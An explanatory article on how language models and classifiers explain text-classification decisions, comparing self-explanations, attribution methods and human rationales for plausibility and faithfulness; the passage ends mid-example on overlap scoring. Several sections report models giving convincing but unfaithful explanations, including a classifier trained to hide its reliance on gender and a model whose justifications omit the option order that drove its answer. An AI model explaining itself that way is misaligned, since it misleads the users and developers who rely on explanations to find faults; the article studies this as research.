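# Extractive self-explanations and human rationales in text classification: plausibility and faithfulness

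## What are extractive self-explanations, attributions and human rationales?

Text classification is the task of assigning a text one label from a fixed set, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, or whether a news article contains evidence of forced labour. Software does this accurately on many tasks, but a label alone doesn't show what in the text produced it. People who want to rely on the label, or find out why it is wrong, usually want to know this. One common remedy is a highlight, a subset of the input's words offered as the reason for the label. Many researchers call this a rationale, but *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, reports the objection that "rationale" implies a human-like intent that a classifier may not have.

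Highlights come from four sources. A human rationale is the set of words that people mark as supporting a label. An extractive self-explanation is the list of words a language model gives when asked what its own classification was based on; it is called "extractive" because every word comes from the input. An attribution method calculates how much each word influenced the output, without using what the model writes about itself. A select-then-predict classifier, such as the one Lei and colleagues built in 2016, has one part that picks words and a second part that predicts the label from those words alone.

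### Trained classifiers and prompted models

A classifier learns from examples how to label text. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple one, a network trained to sort newsgroup posts by topic. The network replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers that captures something of the word's meaning. A layer of detectors then scans short runs of neighbouring words, and the network keeps only each detector's strongest response in the document. It scores each topic with a weighted sum of those responses and picks the topic with the highest score.

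A large language model can classify text without such task-specific training. It continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a researcher can put the review, the question and the permitted labels into the prompt and treat the continuation as the classification. This is called zero-shot prompting. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama 3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The prompt contained a two-sentence film review that opens with "Hints are made to the audience that this film could be a blast" and ends "Alas, these are only hints." Llama 3 labelled the review "Negative". When asked which phrase had most influenced that assessment, it returned the whole second sentence.

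Most readers would probably accept that answer. The only word with strong sentiment in the review is "blast", which is positive and appears in the other sentence, so the complaint must come from the ending. But we can't tell from the answer what produced the label. It may have depended almost entirely on "Alas", or also on "could be", since reviewers often hedge that way before a disappointment.

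To investigate this, a researcher needs a finer measure than the label, normally the probability that the model assigns to it. This is easy to obtain from open models, which give access to the probability of every possible next token. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, compare the probability of the correct answer token with that of the alternative. These probabilities may not be available from closed models. When Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) studied ChatGPT in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, they had to ask it for a confidence between 0 and 1 instead. This figure is cruder because the model generates it as text, with no guarantee that it tracks the underlying probabilities.

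Human rationales usually justify the true label of a text rather than a model's prediction, and annotators can produce them without any model. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that some dataset builders ask annotators for words "supporting" or "determining" the label, while others ask for words that are "essential" or merely "useful", and that such differences affect what annotators mark.

### How attribution methods score words

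An attribution method gives every token a number, positive if the token pushed the model towards the label and negative if it pushed the other way. A researcher turns these numbers into a highlight by keeping the few tokens with the highest ones. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP only require running the model on altered versions of the text. Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation require access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on most closed models.

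**Occlusion** deletes one word and measures the change:

a(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

Here f(x) is the model's score for the label on the full text. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied a similar formula, based on the relative change in log-likelihood, to sentiment networks and found that many words had negative scores. For example, one review in their data calls a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance". Its correct label is negative, and the network performed better without "revelatory".

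Deleting words one at a time can miss their combined effect. In a made-up example, Llama 3 gives "Negative" a probability of 0.95 on the full film review, 0.90 if either "Alas" or "only" is deleted, and 0.50 if both are. Occlusion then credits each word with 0.05, although deleting both lowers the probability by 0.45.

**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes many words at once. It deletes random subsets of the words, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). The linear model's coefficients, limited to a handful of words, are the explanation. In the paper's best-known text example, a classifier separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on unseen examples, but LIME traced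 one of its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class.

**SHAP** borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine adding the words of a text one by one and noting how far the prediction moves when a given word arrives; the word's score is the average of that movement over every possible order of arrival. In the invented example, with the rest of the review in place, "Alas" adds 0.40 if it arrives before "only" and 0.05 if it arrives after, so it scores 0.225. So does "only", and the two scores add up to the full 0.45. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only one way of assigning such additive scores meets three conditions:

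- the scores, together with a baseline, add up to the model's output;
- an absent feature scores zero;
- a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

The number of word subsets doubles with each extra word, so calculating Shapley values exactly is infeasible for most texts. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates them with a weighted regression much like LIME's, but with weights chosen so that the regression recovers Shapley values.

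ChatGPT sometimes refused to classify sentences with words missing, so Huang and colleagues had to add an instruction to do its best regardless. Running the model on many altered copies of a sentence was also slow. One LIME explanation took about 20 minutes, even after they cut the number of copies from the default of 5,000 to an average of 183.

**Gradient times input** doesn't need the altered copies. The gradient measures how much the output would move for a tiny change in each number of a token's vector. Multiplying the gradient by the vector and summing gives a rough estimate of what would happen if the whole vector became zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just A Black Box* that this estimate fails when a unit inside the network has switched off. The unit's gradient is then zero, so the inputs that switched it off receive no credit through it, even when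 switching it off changed the result.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) distributes the output score backward through the network, one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, so the total at every layer equals the original score, leaving aside constant terms in the network. At the input layer, a word's relevance is the sum of the shares assigned to its vector. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) devised the method for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and Arras and colleagues applied it to text.

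Attention layers in language models complicate layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) because they multiply two computed quantities: the vectors that carry information between tokens, and the weights that decide how much each token takes from the others. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares a version of LRP that treats the attention weights as constants with a newer one, AttnLRP, that also passes relevance back through the weights. The choice can change which words rank as most relevant. An attribution used to check a self-explanation is therefore also an approximation, and different methods can disagree about the same prediction.

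### How to ask a model for its reasons

Researchers can get a self-explanation by adding only a sentence or two to the prompt. What they ask for varies a good deal between studies.

Extractive self-explanations can come before or after the label. In the film review example, the model gives the label first and then the explanation. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) describes this kind of explanation as simply another execution of the language model. The model continues a text that now includes its earlier answer, and nothing in the procedure ties the new words to the computation that produced that answer. If the prompt asks for the explanation first, the chosen words are already in the text when the model produces the label and can influence it.

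In 2023, Huang and colleagues tried both orders with ChatGPT on 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard film-review dataset. Accuracy was 92% when the prompt did not ask for an explanation, 88% when the label came first and 85% when the explanation came first. The two orders differ by only three sentences, which is too few to favor either one. The drop from 92% matters for method because asking for an explanation can change the classification it is supposed to explain. The researchers therefore treated each prompt as, in effect, a separate model, and ran occlusion and LIME under the same prompt as the self-explanation.

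Studies also differ in whether the model must give scores. Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score every word and punctuation mark between −1 and 1, to three decimal places. For a review praising a "rare combination of entertainment and education", it gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and zero to the rest. The model made little use of the available precision. When it explained before classifying, it used only 2.72 distinct values per sentence on average, though sentences averaged 18.2 words. The researchers suspected that the format was unnatural, since people cannot produce such scores either, and they also ran prompts that asked only for a list of the most important words, about one word in five. For a review of a film that "takes you inside the rhythms of its subject", the list was "rhythms, experience, watch".

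Studies also differ in how long an explanation they request. Randl and colleagues asked the model for as many phrases as the human annotators had marked in the same text. This makes the two highlights easy to compare, but it also tells the model how many phrases the annotators chose. Brandl and Eberle set a maximum number of individual words for film reviews. For news articles about forced labour, which average 945 tokens, they let the model return whatever parts of the text showed evidence. On both tasks they asked for an explanation only when the model had the label right, so their results don't show what its highlights look like when it is wrong.

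Besides word lists, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models for redactions, in which the model blanks out the important words itself, and counterfactuals, which are edited versions of the text that should receive a different label. In the film review example, Randl and colleagues requested a counterfactual in a separate chat so that the earlier answer would not influence it, and Llama 3 rewrote the ending as "And indeed, these are more than just hints." The words replaced in a counterfactual are an implicit highlight.

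A request for a counterfactual explanation can include a request for an extractive one. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared three set-ups: a fresh prompt, a continuation of the chat in which the model had classified the text, and a two-step request in which the model first identifies the key evidence and then edits it.

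### Why study highlights and not free text?

By default, people and chatbots tend to explain a decision in sentences. These free-text explanations can use any words, and sometimes they need words that are not in the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of two statements about a white race dog, one saying it is on a track and the other that it is in its yard. The statements contradict each other, and the free-text explanation reads "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Neither statement contains that fact, so no selection of their words can express it.

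Highlights offer a better chance of catching an error than free-text explanations do. As Brandl and Eberle argue, an extractive explanation stays within the input, so a researcher can compare it word for word with what people marked. The researcher can also delete the highlighted words and run the classifier again. It is much less clear what to delete to test a free-text explanation, such as the sentence about tracks and yards. Being easier to test does not make highlights accurate, however. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) proposes using highlights as cues to make free-text explanations more faithful, on the premise that highlights are already highly faithful to the basis of a prediction. That premise needs evidence when a model produces the highlights to explain its own prediction.

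Researchers test explanations for plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and researchers usually measure it as overlap with human rationales. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's prediction.

"Alas, these are only hints" is a plausible highlight for a negative review, but its faithfulness is unknown until someone tests it. "Posting" and "Host" are implausible as evidence of atheism, since hardly anyone would mark them, but according to LIME the classifier used them.

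## Why can a convincing explanation be an unfaithful one?

People judge a highlight by comparing it with the text and with the words they would have picked themselves. They can do this for "Alas, these are only hints" without knowing how Llama 3 works. But the highlight is faithful only if it reflects the computation that produced the label "Negative", which readers can't see.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often treated plausibility and faithfulness as the same thing, and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents that reasoning, the judge has no reason to look further.

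Some researchers have concluded that human opinion can't be used to test faithfulness, because people who understood a model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. Comparing explanations with human rationales, the words annotators mark as reasons for a label, doesn't work either. Rationales reflect what people think the model should do, but researchers also need to explain its mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels a negative review "positive" because of the word "blast". A faithful explanation would highlight "blast", but no annotator would have marked that word as a reason for "negative", so a score based on overlap with the annotators' words would penalize the explanation for being accurate.

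Jacovi and Goldberg also ruled out using how well people perform with an explanation as a test of faithfulness. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

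### The four combinations of plausible and faithful

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) contains a real example of each combination. Its classifiers used attention, in which the network gives every word a weight and bases its prediction on the weighted sum of the words' vectors. Many researchers at the time highlighted the words with the largest weights as the explanation.

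A highlight can be both plausible and faithful. One network classified Wikipedia biographies by gender, using labels derived entirely from the pronouns. A person asked for evidence would mark "she" or "his". The network put 99.2% of its attention on those pronouns and classified every test biography correctly, while a version without access to the pronouns was right on only 66.8%.

In a second task, telling physicians from surgeons by their biographies, the faithful highlight looks wrong. The researchers discarded nine in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians, so that a word like "Ms." became a good clue to the profession. The network reached 96.4% accuracy with gender words, on which it put about half its attention, and 93.3% without them. Hardly anyone would mark "Ms." as evidence that somebody is a physician, but this is the highlight that reveals the network's reliance on gender.

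The researchers then hid the fault. They retrained the network with a penalty for attention to gender words:

penalty = −λ log(share of attention on all other words)

The constant λ sets how severe the penalty is. Attention to gender words fell below 0.1%, accuracy stayed at about 96%, and the highlight shifted to words such as "medicine". This highlight is plausible but unfaithful. The network could still use gender because it passes information between neighbouring words before it applies the weights. When the researchers set the remaining weight on pronouns to zero in the Wikipedia task, the same kind of network still classified over 99% of biographies correctly.

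The highlights that were neither plausible nor faithful came from an existing training method that pushes attention as far as possible from its original pattern. In most biographies, nearly all the attention weight landed on a single uninformative word.

Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions with each kind of highlight. They judged whether gender had influenced each prediction, and after each set they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlights captured what drove the model.

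| Highlights shown | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Rating of the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Original, often on gender words | 66% | 3.00 |
| Retrained to avoid gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Mostly on one uninformative word | 0% | 1.00 |

All three classifiers relied on gender. The students rejected the meaningless highlights but gave the misleading ones almost the same rating as the originals. This shows that people can be fooled, but three participants are too few to estimate how often. The correct figure for the middle column is also unknown, because gender words added only about three points of accuracy and many biographies could have received the same label without them.

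"Plausible" is ambiguous, as the rating of 3.00 shows. The students found "Ms." believable as an explanation of a biased classifier's decision, though they would be unlikely to give it as a reason for the label themselves. Overlap with human rationales measures only whether a highlight is a good reason for the label.

### Can people recognize a faithful explanation?

Few user studies test highlights directly, and the results of those that do are discouraging. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked trained undergraduates to predict a classifier's output before and after seeing explanations of its behaviour. The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them foresee the classifier's response to an edited input. For film reviews, LIME raised the students' accuracy by one percentage point from a baseline of 63%,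 with a margin of error of almost ten points either way, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

In Arora, Pruthi and colleagues' *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants edited hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident in its prediction that a review was genuine or fake. The classifier was based on BERT, an older language model adapted to specific tasks by further training. People are barely better than chance at this task, so participants had few expectations of their own to guide them. They made over 40% of their edits on highlighted words. On later reviews without highlights, however, those who had trained with LIME or a popular gradient method did no better than those who had never seen an explanation. General word weights, taken from a simple model trained to imitate BERT, did help.

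In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of a free-text explanation a model relied on. They took step-by-step reasoning that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time and recorded which deletions changed a later sentence. Eighty people then tried to pick which of four sentences had influenced the later one, and were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one problem, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" rather than on the earlier sentence that gave the distance.

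People may judge explanations better when they can compare them. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) showed 99 people headlines suggested by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with various justifications, some of which the models had been told to make false. Participants ranked the false ones lower when they saw several side by side, but trusted them as much as the others when they rated each response separately, which is how people normally see a chatbot's answers. The researchers didn't check whether the ordinary justifications were faithful, so the ranking shows only that people can spot some deliberate falsehoods.

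The clearest mismatch between plausibility and faithfulness comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Participants saw DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science questions and said whether the accompanying text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the reasoning texts that R1 had produced before answering, and for 83% of the arguments that DeepSeek-V3, a different model with no access to R1's computation, had written afterwards to defend the answer.

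In a master's thesis, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) reports that eight people could not tell faithful explanations of hate-speech labels from unfaithful ones. The correlation between their ratings and the true values was below 0.03. This result needs more caution than its summary suggests, because the "true" values came from human rationales, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. That problem does not affect a separate finding that participants' trust when the classification was wrong stayed at 96–98% of its level when the classification was correct.

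### What do tests of faithfulness assume?

If people can't judge faithfulness, researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests had no agreed definition of faithfulness but relied on three assumptions, often unstated. In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that all three fail for large language models.

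The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with identical predictions. An explanation that can make predictions itself, such as a short list of rules, is also unfaithful if its predictions differ from the model's. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers can largely avoid this by using the label's probability instead of a sampled answer. A more basic problem is that two classifiers could make the same predictions on every available review while one relies on the word "Alas" and the other on "only".

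The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method fails if it gives different explanations for two nearly identical inputs with the same output. One such pair is enough to refute faithfulness, but a researcher would have to check an enormous number of pairs to establish it. The test is also hard to apply to text because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that removing even a comma can change a language model's answer, so inputs that look similar to a person may not be similar for the model.

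The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Highlights only make sense if some parts do matter more. The assumption permits deletion tests, in which removing the most important words should change the prediction and removing the least important should not. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are numerical versions of these tests. Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse the assumption, and independence fails in the invented example of "Alas" and "only", where deleting either word has little effect but deleting both has a large one.

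Herrewijnen and colleagues object to deletion tests because a language model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is deleted. They also concede that an unchanged prediction can be evidence against the explanation, since the words in it evidently weren't necessary for the prediction. This second reading seems right if the explanation is meant to identify necessary words. But the model may still have used those words when they were present, even if the remaining words would have been enough on their own.

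Since none of the assumptions holds strictly, Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation method to eventually fail a strict test of faithfulness. An explanation is simpler than the model and leaves information out, so the two will diverge on some inputs, and a determined researcher can find such inputs. They called a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and called for judging faithfulness by degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for only some kinds of input within one task. They left open how to measure the degree of faithfulness and how much is enough.

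### Are language models pushed towards plausibility?

Pruthi and colleagues had to deliberately train a classifier to produce misleading highlights. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that ordinary training already pushes a language model toward misleading self-explanations. The model first learns to continue human-written text, which rewards it for explaining things the way people do. Developers then train it further on human ratings of its answers. Raters can tell whether an explanation is coherent, but they can't see the model's computation, so they can't reward a faithful explanation over one that is merely convincing. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this second stage may make explanations less faithful.

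Researchers asked a model whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. When "plausible" was option B, the model chose it and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When they swapped the options, it chose B again, now "implausible", and explained that midfielders don't usually take throws. Both explanations are about football, and neither mentions the order of the options, the only thing that had changed.

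The argument shows why plausibility is poor evidence of faithfulness in a language model, but not that most self-explanations are unfaithful. If a model classifies film reviews using the same words that people would use, then highlighting the words people would choose gives a faithful explanation, whatever its training rewarded. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

Advait Sarkar goes further in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, arguing that a real explanation of a prediction has to draw on facts about how the model produced it, such as its internal activations or training data. LIME and SHAP qualify because they derive their scores from the model's behaviour. A model that has no access to such facts when it explains itself can't report them, even if one prompt asks for both the label and the explanation. Sarkar calls these self-explanations "exoplanations"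 because they stand outside what they are supposed to explain.

The weak point is the condition about access. When a typical language model continues a conversation, its attention layers use internal vectors it computed for the earlier text, including those that led to the label. Some information about the first computation is therefore available when the model writes the explanation. The model may not use that information, but its availability makes Sarkar's "theoretically impossible" too strong.

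### Can an explanation be informative without describing the mechanism?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a self-explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next, leaving aside the mechanism behind its answers. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, short profiles of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without its explanation. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model.

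The self-explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a self-explanation is only a plausible defence of the answer, since a stronger model should be able to write an equally good defence. Mayne and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A more modest possibility is that a network that gives age a lot of weight when it diagnoses may also tend to mention age when it explains, without drawing on its earlier computation. The explanation would then be informative about the model even if Sarkar is right about the mechanism.

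In the same experiment, 5–15% of self-explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models mispredicted the next answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, saying it would not take "active measures". When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve. These were free-text explanations of decisions about short profiles, so the percentages can't be applied to highlighted words.

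Another reply is that users often care less about the model than about whether its answer is right. Sarkar himself thinks self-explanations can help with this if the interface presents them as arguments to weigh and not as reports. Agarwal and colleagues similarly argue that a student who asks for the value of 5! needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, even if the model had memorized 120. Likewise, if a model flags a long news article as evidence of forced labour and highlights a passage, an editor can read the passage and decide whether it supports the label, however the model arrived at that label.

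This works less well when the user can't check the answer independently. Palod and colleagues chose participants with too little training to solve the science questions. With no explanation, participants accepted 60% of the correct answers and 54% of the wrong ones. With an argument for the answer, they accepted 74% of the correct answers and 58% of the wrong ones. With arguments for and against it, they accepted 68% and 47%, the lowest acceptance of wrong answers in any of the study's five conditions. Each figure rests on only about 100 judgements, so the changes for wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The pattern is still a reason for caution about highlights, because asking for the words that support a label produces a one-sided argument.

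Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to evaluate self-explanations by whether people can act on them, but they still require faithfulness because, in their view, nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strict for the editor, who only needs to check one article, but it is right for a developer who wants to know whether the classifier will work on the next thousand. If the explanation contains "medicine" when the model relied on "Ms.", that developer would leave the fault in place.

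## Where do human rationales come from, and how is agreement with them scored?

Researchers first collected human rationales to train classifiers, not to check explanations. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted a classifier to learn from fewer examples. Labeling a long film review "negative" doesn't show which of its several hundred words mattered, so they asked annotators to highlight those words too. They then deleted the highlights one at a time and trained the classifier to be less confident about each shortened review than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

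Zaidan and colleagues told annotators to highlight words that "would tell someone to see the movie", or not to see it, and added, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." Annotators could skim plot summaries, even if they missed something there. This left a lot to individual judgement. Two students following the same instructions averaged 5 and 10 highlights per review. The second student marked at least part of 70% of the first's highlights, while the first marked at least part of only 42% of the second's.

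### The ERASER benchmark

Other researchers later collected rationales for many tasks, in different formats and with different measures of quality. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven of these datasets, including the film reviews, into one format so that researchers could compare models that give rationales. For six of them, it also reported how well people agree on which words to mark. Two measures of this agreement are Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and F1, which also has a maximum of 1 but does not correct for chance.

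| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Kappa | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome | 4,761 | – | – |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from Wikipedia text | 3,583 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
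| MultiRC | Judge an answer to a question about a passage | 303 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice common-sense question | 28 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Only one medical doctor marked the evidence in each clinical-trial article, so there is no figure for agreement between annotators.

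### Datasets used to test language models

Brandl and Eberle compare self-explanations with human rationales from four sets of annotations, two of them for sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST).

| Dataset | Texts with rationales | Annotators per text | Label | Agreement on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 263 English sentences | about 8 | chosen by the annotator | F1 between demographic groups only |
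| Multilingual SST | 250 sentences in English, Danish and Italian | 2 per language | supplied | kappa 0.73 (English), 0.71 (Danish), 0.64 (Italian) |
| RaFoLa | 989 news articles | 1, or 2 for 100 articles | chosen by the annotator | overlap 0.73 |
| Climate-Fever subset | about 100 claims, each with 5 Wikipedia extracts | 3 | chosen by the annotator | mean pairwise kappa 0.36 |

Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected the SST rationales for *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*. They recruited crowdworkers in six groups, defined by age and ethnicity, to find out whether the groups mark different words, and analysed one annotation per group for each sentence. They also published the annotations they had excluded, most of which came from people whose stated ethnicity did not match their recruitment record. These extra annotations are probably why Brandl and Eberle count about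 eight annotators per sentence rather than six. Brandl and Eberle discarded annotations with the wrong label, averaged the rest and kept the words that about half or more of the remaining annotators had marked.

For the multilingual version, Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues (2022), in *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?*, translated SST sentences by machine, corrected the translations and had native speakers with linguistic training highlight rationales in them. As a check, nine other people guessed the sentiment of 28 examples. They were right 82% of the time with the highlights visible and 70% of the time without them.

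RaFoLa, which Mendez Guzman and colleagues published in 2022, is much harder to annotate. The articles are long, and annotators looked for 11 signs of forced labour defined by the International Labour Organization. Some signs have obvious keywords, such as "hours" and "days", which annotators often marked for excessive overtime. For abuse of vulnerability, the words they marked most often included "work", "workers" and "children", which are common throughout the articles. The overlap of 0.73 comes from the 100 articles that both annotators read. For the other 889, a model's plausibility score measures its agreement with just one person.

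Brandl and Eberle collected the Climate-Fever rationales themselves. They first tried crowdworkers, who struggled with the set-up, and then instructed two students and one of the researchers in person. The annotators marked words in each Wikipedia extract as supporting or contradicting a claim about the climate before choosing a label for the claim. One claim, "The polar bear population has been growing", gave no period or region. One of its extracts mentioned bears but not polar bears, so the annotators had to guess whether it was relevant. Kappa is also harder to compare with the other datasets because each word here could be supporting, contradicting or neither, rather than just marked or unmarked.

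### Choices that change a rationale

**Who picks the label.** Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues let annotators choose the label themselves. They argue that people are bad at explaining other people's decisions, and that a supplied label might suit the intuitions of some groups better than others. Annotators could also answer "no sentiment", so nobody had to justify a sentiment they did not see in the text. The drawback is that people who choose different labels will mark different words. Of the 263 SST sentences, the researchers compared rationales only for the 152 where all six groups chose the same label.

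If researchers supply the label, every annotation can be used, but some annotators have to justify a label they might not have chosen. In Jørgensen and colleagues' check, people who saw only the plain text got 30% of the labels wrong, so at least some of the supplied labels were not obvious. Supplying the label also saved little time in Zaidan and colleagues' study, where two students took about as long to mark a review whose label they knew as to label and mark one themselves.

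An annotator can mark everything that supports the label or stop once the evidence is convincing. DeYoung and colleagues call exhaustive rationales "comprehensive", and they collected new ones for some of the film reviews because Zaidan and colleagues had told annotators not to be exhaustive. If a reviewer complains about the script twice and the annotator marks only the first complaint, a model that highlights the second loses points even though that complaint also supports the label.

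Other instructions can affect human rationales just as much. In e-SNLI, annotators who judged that two sentences contradicted each other had to mark words in both. If they judged that the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, they could mark words only in the second. A model that highlights words in the first sentence in such a case will disagree with the annotators, even if its choice is sensible.

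Taking a majority vote across annotators removes one person's odd choices, but it also removes good evidence when people pick different examples of it. If five of eight annotators mark only "dull" in a review and the other three mark only "tedious", the vote keeps only "dull". In the Climate-Fever subset, supporting words count as 1 and contradicting words as −1, and Brandl and Eberle kept words whose average was above 0.5 or below −0.5. A word that two annotators mark as supporting and the third as contradicting averages 0.33, so it is excluded even though all three considered it relevant.

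Plausibility scores mostly cover labels for which people can point to evidence in the text, because some labels rest on an absence of evidence. No particular words show that a polite comment isn't a personal attack, or make a factual sentence neutral. For this reason, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues left out sentences whose correct label was neutral. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) likewise dropped neutral tweets from the main version of a sentiment dataset because nobody had marked rationales for them.

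### A justification is not a record of a decision

A human rationale is an argument for a label. Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators for words that would persuade someone to see or avoid a film, which may not be the words that shaped the annotators' own opinions. When researchers supply the label, the annotator may not have made any decision to report.

Highlights can't show how annotators weighed the evidence, even when the annotators chose the label themselves. In Zaidan and colleagues' pilot study, one annotator highlighted four passages as reasons to see a film, while another highlighted parts of them as reasons not to see it. One of the passages began, "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". The annotators evidently disagreed about how much the flaws counted.

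Annotators' highlighting habits also affect which words they mark. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) built a statistical model of how people mark reviews, with one part for how strongly a word supports the label and another for the annotator's style. An annotator might dislike stopping in the middle of a phrase, cover several nearby clues with one long highlight, or mark only the strongest few clues when there are many. Zaidan and Eisner found it useful to estimate these habits separately for each person.

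Zaidan and Eisner believed that annotators have some introspective knowledge of how they classify, and their method used rationales to make classifiers more accurate. But this gain only requires the marked words to be good evidence for the label, which they could be even if the annotator chose the label based on a general impression and looked for supporting words afterwards.

For their common-sense questions, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues came closer to asking about the decision itself. They told annotators to mark each word whose removal would make them less confident in their answer. This resembles a deletion test, except that annotators only imagined the deletion and never answered again with the words removed.

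### Scoring one highlight against another

This invented negative review has 20 words, ignoring punctuation: "A slow, tedious thriller with a clumsy script and a predictable ending that no amount of visual style can save." People mark four words: "slow", "tedious", "clumsy" and "predictable". A language model names five: "tedious", "clumsy", "predictable", "no" and "save". Three words are in both lists.

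**Token F1** combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's words that people also marked, 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the people's words that the model found, 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

**Intersection over union** divides the number of shared words by the number that either side marked:

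overlap = 3 / (4 + 5 − 3) = 0.50

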